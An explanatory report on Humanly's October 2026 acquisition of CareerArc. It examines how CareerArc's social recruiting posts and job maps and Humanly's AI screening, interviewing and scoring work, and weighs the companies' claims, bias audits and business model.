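# Humanly's acquisition of CareerArc

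## The October 2026 purchase and the stages of hiring

Humanly is a company in Bellevue, Washington, that sells employers AI software for screening and interviewing job applicants. In October 2026 it bought CareerArc, a company in Burbank, California, that sells employers software for promoting job openings on social media and on maps. Humanly aims mainly at high-volume hiring, which means filling many similar jobs, often hourly ones, from large numbers of applicants.

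Humanly's purchase of CareerArc was a small deal. *Humanly acquires CareerArc, adding recruitment marketing to its AI hiring tools* (Stan, 2026) reported on 14 October that Humanly had 50 employees and that nine of CareerArc's 13 staff were joining them. The companies did not disclose a price. Humanly had raised $52 million from investors and had more than 120 customers, including Microsoft, Domino's and MGM Resorts. CareerArc was its fifth purchase since the start of 2025. Buying several small companies in one market and combining them is called a roll-up.

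CareerArc was founded in 2009. Stan and GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, give 2018 as Humanly's founding year. The University of Washington Information School's *To Prem Kumar, 'AI done right' means putting people first* (2026), a profile of Humanly's chief executive, gives 2020 and places the company in Seattle. GeekWire also placed it in Seattle in 2025 but in Bellevue a year later, so the company has probably moved.

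The purchase combines Humanly's automated chat, screening and interviews with CareerArc's ways of reaching people who have not yet applied. When Humanly last raised funding, in April 2026, Kumar described a plan to deliver vetted, ready-to-hire job seekers to employers on demand, according to a story in *Humanly*, GeekWire's running list of stories about the company. That plan requires a steady supply of job seekers, which gave Humanly a reason to want CareerArc's reach. How much of that supply CareerArc can provide depends on which stages of hiring its products serve.

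### Promotion

If a restaurant chain needs a line cook at one of its branches, a manager might enter the opening in the chain's applicant tracking system (ATS), the software in which an employer keeps its openings, applications and hiring decisions. The chain then has to let people know about the job. Recruitment marketing means promoting an employer and its openings so that people apply, and social recruiting is recruitment marketing through social media posts.

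CareerArc worked only at this stage and had two products, HireSocial and a job map. According to CareerArc, HireSocial uses AI to turn openings into social media posts, publishes them automatically on the profiles of the employer, its recruiters and its other employees, and connects to more than 80 ATS products. It is meant to reach people who are not looking for a job at the chain, or not looking for one at all. The job map is an interactive map on the employer's career site that shows openings by location, so that people who have already reached the site can find the right branch.

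Humanly already did some promotion before the deal. It offered employers a branded form through which a visitor could join a "talent network" without applying for anything, and its software then sent those people matching jobs by email and text message. GeekWire reported at the time that Sprockets, one of the companies Humanly bought in 2025, brought tools for sourcing, or looking for candidates instead of waiting for them to apply. The form and the messages only reach people who have already come across the employer, whereas HireSocial is meant to put the cook's job in front of strangers scrolling through a social network.

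### Application, and why there are so many

When someone sees the post and applies, the application goes into the ATS. Humanly's software can serve as the ATS or run alongside another one, according to *Humanly*, an entry in the vendor directory of the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), a professional body. The entry contains the company's own description of its product, in which contact with the applicant starts as soon as the application arrives.

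A quick automatic reply is worth paying for because many employers now receive more applications than their staff can read. LinkedIn reported on 1 October 2026 that global hiring was down 30% on pre-pandemic levels, while applications per applicant were up 30%. LinkedIn's figures do not include the number of applicants, but if that number had stayed the same, there would be about 86% more applications for every hire (1.30 divided by 0.70 is 1.86). Suppose the restaurant chain used to receive 100 applications for each cook's job and now receives 186. At three minutes each, reading them takes a little over nine hours instead of five. Over 200 openings a year, that is 1,860 hours, roughly the working year of one full-time recruiter.

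LinkedIn has a commercial interest in these figures. It published them in its announcement of Hiring Assistant 2, an AI agent it markets to recruiters as a way to reduce this kind of work. It also reported there that 64% of recruiting professionals in the United States find it increasingly hard to know whom to trust and what is real when they assess candidates. Besides having more to read, recruiters therefore learn less about a candidate from a polished application than they used to.

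One cause of the rise is a shortage of openings. Appcast, which sells recruitment advertising, described a "low-hire, low-fire" market in its 2026 benchmark report, according to Recruiting Headlines' *Hackajob hits $1M in ARR, New CEO at Employ*. When few people quit, few jobs become vacant, and job seekers have to apply to more employers.

The other cause is that applying has become easier. Many sites let a person apply with one click, and generative AI can write a tailored CV or cover letter in moments. Kumar said in 2025 that employers were "being flooded with applicants driven by AI-enabled applying", in a company statement reposted in HR Tech Feed's *Humanly Acquires 3 Companies including Qualifi*. LinkedIn also names AI as a reason for the volume. Neither company is a neutral source, but the explanation is plausible. The effect probably reinforces itself, because it makes sense for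 applicants to send more applications as the odds on each one fall, which lowers the odds again for everyone. It is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from scarce jobs and how much from easy applying, since a person who sends 30% more applications may be doing so for either reason or both.

The rise in applications also affects employers unevenly. Stan cites a survey by Morgan McKinley, a recruitment firm, in which a quarter of employers said that rising application numbers were slowing their screening. Presumably the rest either had no such rise or were coping with it. In the same survey, 23% of candidates said that being assessed by AI would make them far less likely to apply, so an employer that uses AI to handle the volume may lose some applicants, and not necessarily the weakest.

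Employers were leaving applications unanswered before generative AI. Kumar graduated in 2006, and in the University of Washington Information School's profile he remembers refreshing his email every few minutes for replies that never came. Humanly claimed in 2025 that its technology helps employers reach "the 95% of applicants who are often overlooked", but that figure comes from the company's own publicity.

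Employers with many applications can still lack suitable ones, so buying a company that brings in more applicants can make sense even in these conditions. A branch with 186 applications for a cook's job may find that most of the applicants live too far away or cannot work evenings. Kumar's 2025 statement mentioned both the flood of applicants and high turnover, which keeps employers hiring for the same jobs. Such employers need promotion that changes who applies, and CareerArc's posts and maps could increase the number of applications without doing that.

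### Screening, selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Screening means deciding which applicants go on to the next stage. For the cook's job, the chain might ask whether applicants can legally work in the country, can work weekend shifts and have kitchen experience. Before the deal, CareerArc sold no products for this stage. Humanly's software already sent applicants questions like these by chat, and Humanly also listed automated scoring and ranking of candidates among its features.

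Most applicants drop out here. The usual check on whether this happens evenly across groups starts with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who pass a stage of hiring. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, flags a selection procedure when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. Suppose 100 men and 80 women apply to the chain for cooks' jobs over a year, and 60 of the men and 36 of the women pass the screening.

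- The men's selection rate is 60 out of 100, or 60%.
- The women's selection rate is 36 out of 80, or 45%.
- The ratio of the two is 45 divided by 60, or 75%, which is below 80%, so the rule flags the screening.

If 39 women had passed instead of 36, their rate would have been 48.75% and the ratio about 81%, so there would have been no flag. With numbers this small, chance can produce a gap or hide one, which is a good reason to treat the rule as a prompt for a closer look. A flag is a reason to ask whether the procedure measures something the job requires, but it does not establish that the employer discriminated.

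The result also depends on which stage the employer looks at. If women pass both the screening and the interview at 85% of the men's rate, neither stage falls below the rule's threshold. But the ratio over the two stages together is 0.85 times 0.85, or about 72%, which does. An employer that buys screening and interviewing from the same vendor would need to check the combined figure as well as each stage. All these rates count only people who applied, so they leave out anyone who never saw the post about the cook's job.

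The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws against discrimination at work. The Guidelines set out how an employer can show that a procedure with unequal results is job-related and necessary to the business.

The standing of the Uniform Guidelines is now in doubt. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, a law firm's note to clients, describes a June 2026 opinion in which the Justice Department concluded that the Guidelines' approach to unequal results conflicts with Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets the rules for hiring federal employees, then removed references to the Guidelines from those rules,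 effective 31 July.

The EEOC plans to go further and rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the agency had not yet issued a final rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal went to the White House for review in October. The EEOC says the rescission would not change how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines. NT Lakis, writing about the change to the federal hiring rules, expected only a limited practical effect on private employers. Employers can still calculate and compare selection rates without the Guidelines.

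### Interview, offer and first weeks

Applicants who pass the screening go on to an interview. In many companies a recruiter or manager still conducts it, but companies can use an AI interviewer for the first round. This software asks applicants questions by voice or video, records the answers, and in some products scores them. Humanly offered interviews by chat, voice and video before the deal, and Qualifi, another of its 2025 purchases, added automated phone tools. In November 2026 Kumar said the company was interviewing about 9,000 job seekers a day for entry- and mid-level jobs.

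Kumar's case for automating interviews goes back to the same job search in 2006. He and a friend, who had taken the same classes and had similar internships, applied to the same company and compared notes. The interviewers had pressed her on technical skills but asked him mostly about communication. He suspected gender bias, though he allowed that it could have been inconsistency. Software that asks everyone the same questions would remove that difference, but it would not ensure that the questions are good or the scoring is fair, which have to be tested separately.

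The next stage is the offer. Humanly's entry in the SHRM directory lists interview scheduling, offers and onboarding (the paperwork and introductions of a new employee's first days). The chain has now hired its cook, and older recruiting software would have stopped here.

In high-volume hiring, the first weeks on the job matter almost as much as the offer, because if a cook leaves in the third week, the chain has to advertise the job again. Humanly moved into this stage earlier in 2026 when it bought Anthill, whose AI platform helps companies keep in touch with and support frontline employees. Humanly presented that purchase as a way to improve retention as well as hiring. GeekWire reported that Humanly planned to keep Anthill running while it explored how to build Anthill's functions into its own platform.

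## CareerArc's job posts and job maps

CareerArc's HireSocial and Job Maps both start from an employer's list of openings and end when someone goes on to apply.

### How HireSocial turns an opening into posts

When the restaurant chain enters the cook's job in its ATS, the listing also appears in a feed, a file in a standard format that other software can read. HireSocial picks up the new opening from the feed. CareerArc tells customers that they need no security review, because the software reads only job listings and the public career site and has no access to candidate data. The feed connection is included in the Growth plan, at $959 a month, and the Enterprise plan, which has no list price. On the Starter plan, at $196 a month, the customer can add up to ten jobs without a feed.

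HireSocial's AI then writes captions from the job description. The software automatically detects the employer's logo and colours and uses them in images for the posts. It can also use the career site to create posts about benefits or company culture, which keep the employer visible when it has no jobs to fill. If the chain marks the cook's job as a priority, the job moves up the publishing queue and gets extra AI suggestions.

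Someone at the chain has to approve the posts. CareerArc's *Automate candidate sourcing on social media* lists editing the captions and images as optional, and one click approves 30 days of posts. CareerArc advertises a set-up time of under ten minutes for ten jobs, including approving what its *Automated social recruiting for recruiters* describes as hundreds of posts. Nobody can read 300 posts in ten minutes, so a caption that gets the cook's shifts wrong could easily go out. The risk depends on how often the AI makes such mistakes.

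HireSocial publishes the approved posts on a schedule. It can post to the company's profiles on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X, and to the personal profiles of recruiters and other employees on LinkedIn and X. The software uses the ATS to match recruiters with their own openings, which it posts to their profiles. Other employees use a link to authorise posts to their LinkedIn profiles. They choose how often to post and, according to CareerArc's *Automated social recruiting for continuous hiring*, never have to log in again, though they can pause or disconnect at any time. Friends of a waiter at the chain may therefore see a post in the waiter's name that the waiter has neither written nor read. Personal profiles are valuable to employers because people trust someone they know, but that trust may weaken if the posts are obviously automatic.

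Finally, HireSocial counts the clicks on each post and shows them on a dashboard. The two larger plans add leaderboards.

Writing the posts is the only step that clearly depends on AI. Reading the feed, matching jobs to recruiters, publishing on a schedule and counting clicks are ordinary automation, and CareerArc did much of this before it advertised AI captions. An earlier version had "magic posts", which CareerArc described as combining jobs, text, hashtags and images that carried similar tags. Neither version scores or selects people. The social networks' ranking software determines who sees a post, and CareerArc can only adapt to it, such as by advising recruiters to post regularly because LinkedIn's algorithm favours consistency.

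CareerArc does not appear to sell paid promotion. Its price list contains no advertising product, and it describes the clicks it counts as organic, meaning nobody paid a social network for them. CareerArc says many customers buy ads themselves, first publishing posts unpaid and then paying to promote the ones that do best.

### How Job Maps works

Job Maps also copies openings from the ATS feed. It places each one on a map as a pin, which the employer can design to match its brand. Visitors to the career site can zoom in by hand or press a "Find Me" button to zoom to their own location. They can then open a job from the pins or the list beside the map and click to apply. When the chain fills the cook's job and removes it from the ATS, the pin should disappear without anyone editing the map.

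CareerArc sets no limit on the number of locations or openings, and an employer with several brands can put them all on one map. Inspire Brands, a restaurant group, has one map for all its brands and a separate map for each. CareerArc's description of the product doesn't mention AI, and the map is older than the current wave of generative AI. *CareerArc 2.0* (David, 2018) linked to maps already running at Starbucks, Ulta Beauty and UPS.

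A job map suits employers with many branches and jobs that people want close to home. It depends on HireSocial or another source to bring people to the career site.

### From internships to 13 employees

CareerArc started as Internships.com, a marketplace where companies posted internships and students searched for them. In February 2011 it bought TweetMyJobs, which charged employers to send job listings to groups of job seekers on Twitter. According to ERE, a news site for recruiters, TweetMyJobs had a quarter of a million users and more than 10,000 Twitter channels, and sent 50,000 to 75,000 tweets a day. HireSocial descends from this business, which already produced posts in very large numbers.

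By 2012 the company had added a third business, outplacement, which is help that employers buy for workers they lay off. socalTECH's *HireRight Launches Outplacement Service Powered By CareerArc* (2012) reported that HireRight was launching an outplacement service that ran on CareerArc's software, which CareerArc sold as CareerBeam.

CareerArc sold its original business first. Chegg, an education company, bought Internships.com in October 2014 for $10 million in cash and $1 million in shares, according to EdSurge's *Chegg Buys Internships.com for $11M* (2014). Lincoln International's *CareerArc Group has sold Internships.com to Chegg*, an announcement by the bank that advised the seller, put the site's audience at about 6 million student visitors a year. In July 2015 CareerArc (2015) renamed its two remaining products. TweetMyJobs became CareerArc Social Recruiting, and CareerBeam became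 CareerArc Outplacement. The company now presented itself as serving employers both when they hire people and when they let them go.

In January 2019 CareerArc (2019) announced a $30 million funding round led by the private equity firm PeakEquity Partners. PeakEquity said it invested in software companies with revenues of $15 million to $50 million, which gives a rough idea of CareerArc's size at the time. By May the company had grown its headcount by about 20% in three months, according to socalTECH's *CareerArc Grows In LA, Names New VPs* (2019). In July it had more than 100 employees and, according to its chief executive, Robin Richards, 1,000 customers. In Built In's *CareerArc's CEO Robin D. Richards* (2019), Richards named outplacement as the company's biggest opportunity for growth.

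A year later CareerArc sold its outplacement business to Gi Group, an Italian staffing and HR company, which renamed it Intoo USA. The outplacement staff moved with the business, according to Ju's *CareerArc Outplacement is now Intoo USA* (2020). Richards became chairman of Intoo USA's board and handed CareerArc over to Jim Bramante, a board member from PeakEquity. The sale left CareerArc with only social recruiting, a change Richards called an "important company pivot" in *What's next for CareerArc*.

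In April 2024, CareerArc bought Lumina, whose software turns job listings into videos. Lumina's founder, Brian Forrester, was by then CareerArc's chief executive. In February 2025, under another chief executive, Stephen Roos, CareerArc launched HireSocial, which replaced CareerArc Social Recruiting (CareerArc, 2025). HireSocial's Enterprise plan was the old product renamed, and its new Growth plan was for employers with little time or expertise.

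The company had shrunk considerably by then. It claimed more than a thousand enterprise clients in 2018 and just over 300 employers in 2025, and Stan counted 13 employees at the sale to Humanly. The drop in staff exaggerates the decline somewhat, since many of the 2019 staff worked in outplacement and left with it, and automation lets fewer people serve more customers. But selling outplacement does not readily explain the loss of social recruiting customers, because the 2018 figure counted users of the recruitment software. The 2019 investors probably did not get the growth they had hoped for. Whether they lost money depends on what Gi Group and Humanly paid, and Humanly's price is not public.

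### What the customer figures measure

CareerArc claims that one customer, the industrial parts distributor Applied Industrial Technologies, went from getting 2% of its applicants through social media to getting 20%. The figures come from a testimonial by the distributor's talent acquisition manager. The full quotation compares "less than 2% of our online applicants" with "as many as 20% of candidates last fiscal year", so the two percentages may not have the same base.

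Social media's share of applicants can also rise largely because applications from other sources fall. Suppose an employer gets 10,000 applicants a year, 200 of them from social media. If the other 9,800 hold steady, social media must bring in 2,450 applicants to reach a 20% share. If the employer cuts its job board advertising and the other applications fall to 4,000, social media needs to bring in only 1,000. Total applicants rise by 2,250 in the first case and fall by 5,000 in the second. The testimonial doesn't give applicant totals or the number of hires.

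The other prominent figure comes from Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, whose recruiting coordinator credits the job map with more than 59,000 job clicks in 2024, or about 160 a day. Visitors to a map are already on the employer's career site, and many would presumably have found the same jobs through a search box. The click count therefore does not measure how many applicants an employer would lose without the map.

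Clicks are also several steps away from hires. Someone may click twice, read the pay and leave, or give up halfway through the form. In its announcement of the Lumina purchase, CareerArc (2024) reported that a pharmaceutical company added a video to one posting on a job board and saw the apply rate, roughly the share of viewers who apply, rise from 12.13% to 28.28%. At the lower rate, 59,000 clicks would produce about 7,200 applications, and at the higher rate about 16,700. If the employer hired one applicant in 100, that would mean 72 hires or 167. A pharmaceutical job posting is a poor guide to a craft shop, but the same number of clicks can lead to very different numbers of hires.

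CareerArc's totals are more informative than its testimonials because they cover all customers, not just the happiest. In 2025 HireSocial published 1.4 million posts on 7,123 profiles and recorded 4.2 million job clicks. That is nearly four posts a week per profile and three clicks per post. Three clicks is not much, though a post costs almost nothing to make. In a 2018 review on GetApp, a software comparison site, a customer in consumer goods complained that CareerArc focused more on how often it posted than on what suited the customer's strategy. The review predates HireSocial, but the 2025 totals show that HireSocial also relies on volume.

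CareerArc also claims to have saved its customers 230,159 hours in 2025. That is about ten minutes for each of 1.4 million posts, well below the 25 minutes the company says a recruiter needs to make one by hand. Even so, the total includes time that most employers would never have spent. The roughly 300 customers averaged more than 4,500 posts each that year, and few would have written that many themselves.

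In another headline, CareerArc promises "100x more job clicks" in four months, but it does not name the customer. The most likely candidate is YMCA of the Rockies, which reported nearly 2,000 more job clicks from social media in four months than in the whole previous year. If so, the previous year's total was only about 20 clicks.

An employer would need a controlled comparison to find out whether HireSocial produces hires. The restaurant chain could pick half of its cities at random and publish posts only for the branches there. It would choose whole cities because someone who sees a post about one branch may apply to another across town. The chain would spend the same on job boards in both halves, then count suitable applicants, hires and cooks still there after three months. It would have to count them from every source, since some people who click on a post would otherwise have applied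 through a job board.

Such a test needs many openings. Suppose the chain normally fills half of its jobs within a month, and HireSocial raises that to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the chain would need nearly 400 openings in each half, and more if jobs in the same city tend to fill at the same speed. A chain with 200 openings a year could not run this test alone, but CareerArc could have pooled openings from several customers. Job Maps would be easier to test because the career site could show the map to a random half of its visitors and a plain list to the rest, and the employer could compare the two groups' completed applications.

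### The argument over job boards

CareerArc argues that employers only rent attention on job boards. They pay to reach people who are looking for work, compete for them with employers that have bigger budgets, and disappear from view when the money runs out. A post on an employee's profile costs nothing extra to show, and other people can share it. CareerArc argues that people can keep seeing such a post after a budget is spent.

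The company also argues that job boards miss most of the people an employer might want. It gives the share of candidates not on job boards as 75% on one page and 70% on another. A table in CareerArc's *Social recruiting vs job boards* has a "yes" for higher-quality candidates next to the company's own product and a "no" next to job boards. But CareerArc also says that 75% of candidates plan to stay in their jobs for the next two years, which makes them hard to recruit. Suppose 1,000 cooks see the chain's opening, and 250 are looking for work while 750 are not. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second apply, the chain gets 25 applications from people who were looking and seven or eight from the rest.

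The main argument for job boards is that they gather people who want a job now. A branch that needs a cook this weekend has little use for someone who may consider changing jobs next year. Joveo, which sells job advertising software, makes this argument and points out that most employers build their recruitment advertising around job boards. Joveo has as much interest in its conclusion as CareerArc has in the opposite one, but CareerArc concedes that paid ads help fill openings quickly.

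Cost per click is a rough way to compare the two. HireSocial's 4.2 million clicks average at most 14,000 per employer. The Growth plan costs $834 a month when paid annually, or about $10,000 a year, so an employer with the average number of clicks would pay about 70 cents per click. Large employers on the Enterprise plan probably raise the average number of clicks, so a small chain might pay several times as much for each one. The chain could compare its own figure with what it pays a job board per click, but it would also need to know how many clicks from each source lead to a hire.

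The distinction between owned and rented channels is also less clear than CareerArc's argument requires. An employer does not own its LinkedIn page as it owns its website, because LinkedIn decides how many people see each post and can change that at any time. Employees' profiles belong to the employees, who take their contacts with them when they leave. Job boards have moved onto social media. Monster's *Social Job Ads* offers employers paid ads there that reach people beyond their own followers, while unpaid posts reach those people only if somebody shares them or the network spreads them.

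The career site is the channel that an employer really controls, and Job Maps makes the site easier to use. The site can also bring in free traffic because Google shows well-structured listings from career sites in its search results, according to Recruiting News Network. But in an older SHRM article, a recruiting expert said that career sites probably bring in fewer applicants than employers expect.

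HireSocial's value to Humanly's customers depends largely on whether hourly workers see the posts. HireSocial can publish on personal profiles only on LinkedIn and X, and LinkedIn is mainly a network for office workers. The same SHRM article mentioned Jobcase, a site meant to be something like LinkedIn for hourly workers, which suggests that LinkedIn was not serving them well. The restaurant chain could still reach cooks through its company pages on Facebook and Instagram, but it would lose much of the benefit of employees' own networks, which is one of HireSocial's main selling points. Hospitals looking for nurses may be a better fit, because they have trouble finding enough qualified people among active job seekers. VON Canada, a home care organisation, says in a testimonial that HireSocial brought it more candidates with the right credentials in the right places, though it gives no figures.

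## Humanly's AI screening and interviews

Someone who follows one of CareerArc's posts to the cook's job and applies there is no longer using CareerArc's software. If the restaurant chain also uses Humanly, Humanly's chatbot sends her the next message. She may then complete both screening and an interview before anyone at the chain looks at her application.

### From the first message to the interview

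The chatbot contacts her within minutes by web chat, text message or phone. According to Humanly, it answers questions about the job, can direct her to a more suitable opening, and sends reminders. She does not need to create an account. The company also says in its SHRM directory entry, *Humanly (humanly.io)*, that people can apply on their phones through a conversation in their own language, which could help a chain whose kitchen staff speak several languages.

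The software then asks the screening questions and scores the answers against criteria the chain's staff chose beforehand. Humanly lists availability, location, work authorisation, certifications, experience and skills among the possible criteria. The software moves only the applicants who meet the criteria on to scheduling, and records the results, including disqualifications, in the chain's ATS. A recruiter could look up a rejected applicant there, but Humanly does not describe that as a required step.

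Suppose the applicant can work every weekend shift except Sunday mornings. A yes-or-no question on a form would force her to pick one answer. Humanly calls such questions "consistent but rigid" and offers conversation instead, which lets her explain. Someone still has to decide whether that availability is enough, and Humanly has not published how its software treats partial answers. If the chain has set no rule, the language model presumably decides.

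Scheduling involves the least judgement. Humanly's software books interviews through the employer's calendars. An AI interview needs no appointment, so a candidate can do it at midnight after a shift at her current job.

### The AI interview and the score

Humanly launched the video version of its AI interviewer in July 2025 with a demonstration. An AI copy of an employee, Sarah Bernstein, interviewed the real Bernstein for a fictional customer support job. GeekWire described the copy as realistic but a little robotic, with no surprise or laughter. Humanly now offers several ready-made interviewers, including Sloane, for "deskless workers" in fields such as hospitality and logistics.

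The chain's staff can write the questions, set the length, choose the interviewer's tone and persona, and adjust the scoring, or they can ask Humanly to help. Every applicant for the job then answers the same questions.

Humanly's *AI Interview Scoring*, an article for recruiters, is the company's fullest account of how its software scores answers. The software first transcribes the interview. A language model then searches the transcript for evidence of the traits the employer wants, such as communication or problem-solving, and weights each answer by how closely it matches the behaviour the employer has defined as successful. The software removes names and demographic signals in the early stages of scoring. The recruiter receives a score, a written explanation and the transcript.

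In 2025 Humanly published a sample scorecard that rated an applicant for a customer service job on six criteria. The applicant got 5 out of 5 for communication, comfort with technology and initiative, 4 for experience and cultural fit, and 3 for the combined criterion of problem solving and product knowledge. The overall score was the plain average, 4.33, and the software recommended moving the applicant to the next round. A plain average can hide a serious weakness. A cook with 5 on five criteria and 1 on food safety would also average 4.33. The employer could presumably give food safety more weight, but only if someone there thought to do so.

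Humanly's descriptions conflict on whether the way a person speaks affects the score. According to the scoring article, the software adds data on tone, timing and sentiment to the transcript. But the same article gives recruiters a script for answering fairness concerns, in which the system "looks only at the content of what is said". The software might record tone without scoring it, though Humanly does not explain this. Whether speaking style is scored matters to applicants who are nervous or have a strong accent. Elsewhere, Humanly warns employers that voice screening can penalise accents and that video can penalise people with certain disabilities.

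Humanly has not published the weights behind its scores, how often the scores agree with recruiters' ratings, or whether high scorers do better at work. It advises customers to check how well the scores and ratings agree by rating a few transcripts each week and comparing their ratings with the software's.

### Who decides after the score

The employer chooses how to use the scores. Humanly's *Meet Every Candidate, Anytime With AI Interviewers* describes three options, which are automatic ranking, a shortlist drawn up by Humanly's recruiters, or transcripts and key points for the employer's staff to review.

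Humanly advertises that the AI interviewer advances qualified candidates automatically. It also tells recruiters that the product "allows for human review before any automated outcome moves forward", but an employer can have a review step and not use it. Another of Humanly's suggested scripts promises applicants that a recruiter will review their responses before any decision. Whether a recruiter does so depends on the employer's settings and habits. If 60 people complete the interview and the branch manager opens only the top ten results, the other 50 are in practice rejected because of their rank.

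People do more of the work after this. A hiring manager can move the applicant forward in a mobile app, then meet her in person or on a video call. The company sells Humanly's *AI Notetaker* for video calls, which joins the meeting, transcribes it and attaches a summary to her record. Humanly advises employers to leave the final decision to a recruiter or manager.

### Training data and bias audits

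Humanly trains its scoring models on interviews that recruiters and hiring experts have reviewed. GeekWire reported in October 2025 that the company draws on millions of transcripts from its chat and video products. For the video interviewer, Humanly analysed more than 4 million interview interactions and worked with Katherine Hilton, a linguistics lecturer at Stanford, and Grin Lord, whose company mpathic analyses workplace communication. Humanly aimed to reduce bias and make predictions more accurate, but its product pages contain no results from that work.

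A model trained on recruiters' ratings learns to predict how recruiters would rate an answer, which may differ from how well the person would do the job. If recruiters tended to mark down short answers from people who would have made good cooks, the model would probably score those answers low too. Removing names would not prevent this, because the pattern is in the answers. Humanly could instead train its models on which new employees stayed and performed well. It now sells software for the first weeks of a job and might be able to collect that information, but the scoring article does not mention using it.

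The only publicly described outside bias evaluation dates from early 2024, more than a year before the video interviewer. FairNow (2024), a company that sells tools for managing AI risk, tested Humanly's chatbot with artificial conversations designed to provoke biased replies. It also reviewed how Humanly manages its AI and rated it "high-quality, rigorous, and low-risk". FairNow published this as a case study promoting both companies, but did not disclose the number of conversations, the groups it compared or the size of any differences. Such a test can detect whether a chatbot treats people differently when they present themselves differently, but not whether real women and men pass the screening at similar rates.

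In *Ensuring Responsible AI*, Humanly claims that it has regular outside audits and that its chatbot did excellently in independent bias reviews, but its summary contains no figures. Its advice to employers in *AI Interview Bias Audit* is stricter. The article explains how to compare selection rates and tells buyers to ask for the vendor's most recent independent audit. It also describes the audit that New York City requires, which must be public and no more than a year old. Humanly does not appear to have published such an audit of its own AI interviewer. It advertises software that continuously monitors differences between groups, but the results presumably go to customers.

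Humanly's rival Eightfold published bias audit results by sex, race and age in *AI Interviewer, audited for bias* (2026). BABL AI, an outside firm, conducted the audit, and the paper notes where the data are synthetic. Eightfold's pass is not evidence about Humanly's product, but its publication makes trade secrecy a less convincing reason for Humanly not publishing its own results. Missing data are a better excuse, since many applicants do not disclose their race or sex. Humanly rightly warns that a pass rate for women means little if only 30% of applicants answered the question.

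### Interviews, conversations and profiles

Humanly was helping companies interview about 250,000 candidates a month in October 2025, according to GeekWire. In April 2026, GeekWire reported around 9,000 interviews a day, or about 270,000 in a 30-day month. The volume seems to have changed little over those six months.

It is less clear what counts as an interview. In May 2025 GeekWire reported that Humanly "screens" 250,000 new candidates a month, and a year later Humanly wrote that it "engages" more than that. Humanly claimed more than 5 million interviews both when it announced its 2025 funding round and in May 2026, although 250,000 interviews a month would have added about 3 million in between. Humanly may have reused an old figure. But the monthly number probably includes many people who only answered screening questions by text, since Humanly had counted the two together before. In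 2023 GeekWire reported more than a million "candidate screening conversations and interviews" for the previous year.

Humanly also claims 600 million candidate profiles. This much larger number counts records about people, such as their work history and contact details. Humanly builds its database from online sources, partnerships with ATS companies and employers that agree to contribute, so someone could have a profile without having heard of Humanly. It also owns Teamable, a service that lets recruiters research and contact possible candidates. Under Teamable's *Privacy Policy*, people can opt out by email, though the company may keep their information afterwards for purposes such as recording the request.

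Humanly has a transcript and usually a score for each candidate it has interviewed. Even if each of the 5 million interviews was with a different person, that would be less than 1% of the number of profiles. At 9,000 interviews a day, it would take about 180 years to interview everyone in the database.

### From selling software to supplying candidates

Prem Kumar, Andrew Gardner and Bryan Leptich founded Humanly. The start-up programme Y Combinator, which lists the company in its winter 2020 group, gives the founding year as 2019, but two other dates have also been reported. Kumar had spent a decade at Microsoft, where he helped bring LinkedIn's data into other products. When Humanly bought three companies in October 2025, it said he saw similar potential in building the world's largest database of AI-interviewed candidates.

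That ambition became the company's main plan in April 2026. Humanly had sold employers tools for assessing their own applicants. It now also wants to supply candidates it has already interviewed, as a staffing agency would. Kumar told GeekWire, "we're just giving you the candidate themselves." The attraction is the size of the job placement market, which GeekWire put at $500 billion, compared with $14 billion for recruiting software.

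Under the new model, the restaurant chain would tell Humanly that it needs a cook and receive candidates who have already passed an interview. To find enough of them, Humanly is partnering with job marketplaces, which it estimated could give it access to 20 million job seekers within a year. At its current pace, it could interview about a sixth of those job seekers in that time.

Interviews also go out of date, especially for hourly work. A cook who did well in March may have found a job by April, so Humanly would have to keep checking who is still available. An interview meant for many employers must rely on general questions, so the chain would lose some of the benefit of choosing its own questions. Humanly did not say in its announcement whether it would offer candidates interviewed for one employer to another.

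Humanly has begun to change its prices accordingly. Its website lists AI video interviews at $3 to $30 each, including screening and scheduling. If 60 of the 186 applicants for the cook's job reached the interview, the chain would pay $180 to $1,800. Over 200 openings a year, that would be $36,000 to $360,000, compared with the $75,000 Humanly gives as a recruiter's salary. Humanly also offers a service run by people, in which a "talent partner" supplies ten qualified candidates a day for $10,000 per role.

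Employers can now also pay per candidate or per hire, but Humanly's announcement gives no prices for either option. Paying per candidate gives Humanly an incentive to pass too many people, because its own assessment determines who counts as qualified. A chain that receives poor candidates can stop buying, but it may take months to notice. Paying per hire is safer for the employer, though a cook who leaves in the third week would still count as a hire unless the contract excludes such cases.

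### Funding, revenue and losses

The change of plan came with a $25 million funding round led by SEEK Investments. Humanly publishes its revenue growth but not its revenue. Kumar said in October 2025 that revenue had tripled that year, and in April 2026 that it had grown 3.9 times over the previous seven months. Those periods overlap, so multiplying the two figures would count some of the growth twice.

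The number of interviews barely rose during those seven months, so the growth probably came from elsewhere. Much of it may have come from customers of the three companies Humanly bought in October 2025, and the rest from higher prices or more products per customer. Customer counts do little to explain the growth because the sources differ. GeekWire reported more than 100 customers in October 2025 and more than 120 in April 2026, whereas Humanly claimed hundreds of employers in a press release that HR Tech Feed published as *Humanly Raises $25M Series B to Help Companies Hire Faster* (2026). The larger figure may include separate employers, such as franchise owners, that share one contract.

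In October 2025 Kumar said that Humanly was intentionally unprofitable because it was investing in infrastructure ahead of demand. This is common for investor-funded companies. Earlier that year he had said that Humanly had plenty of money and did not need to raise more. Coverage of Humanly's 2026 funding round contains no update on profit.

The reported funding total of $52 million does not match the announced rounds. GeekWire's running list includes headlines about rounds of $0.8 million, $4.2 million and $12 million. With the $7 million raised in 2025, these add up to $24 million, the total Humanly gave that year. Adding $25 million brings the sum to $49 million, which leaves $3 million of the reported total unexplained.

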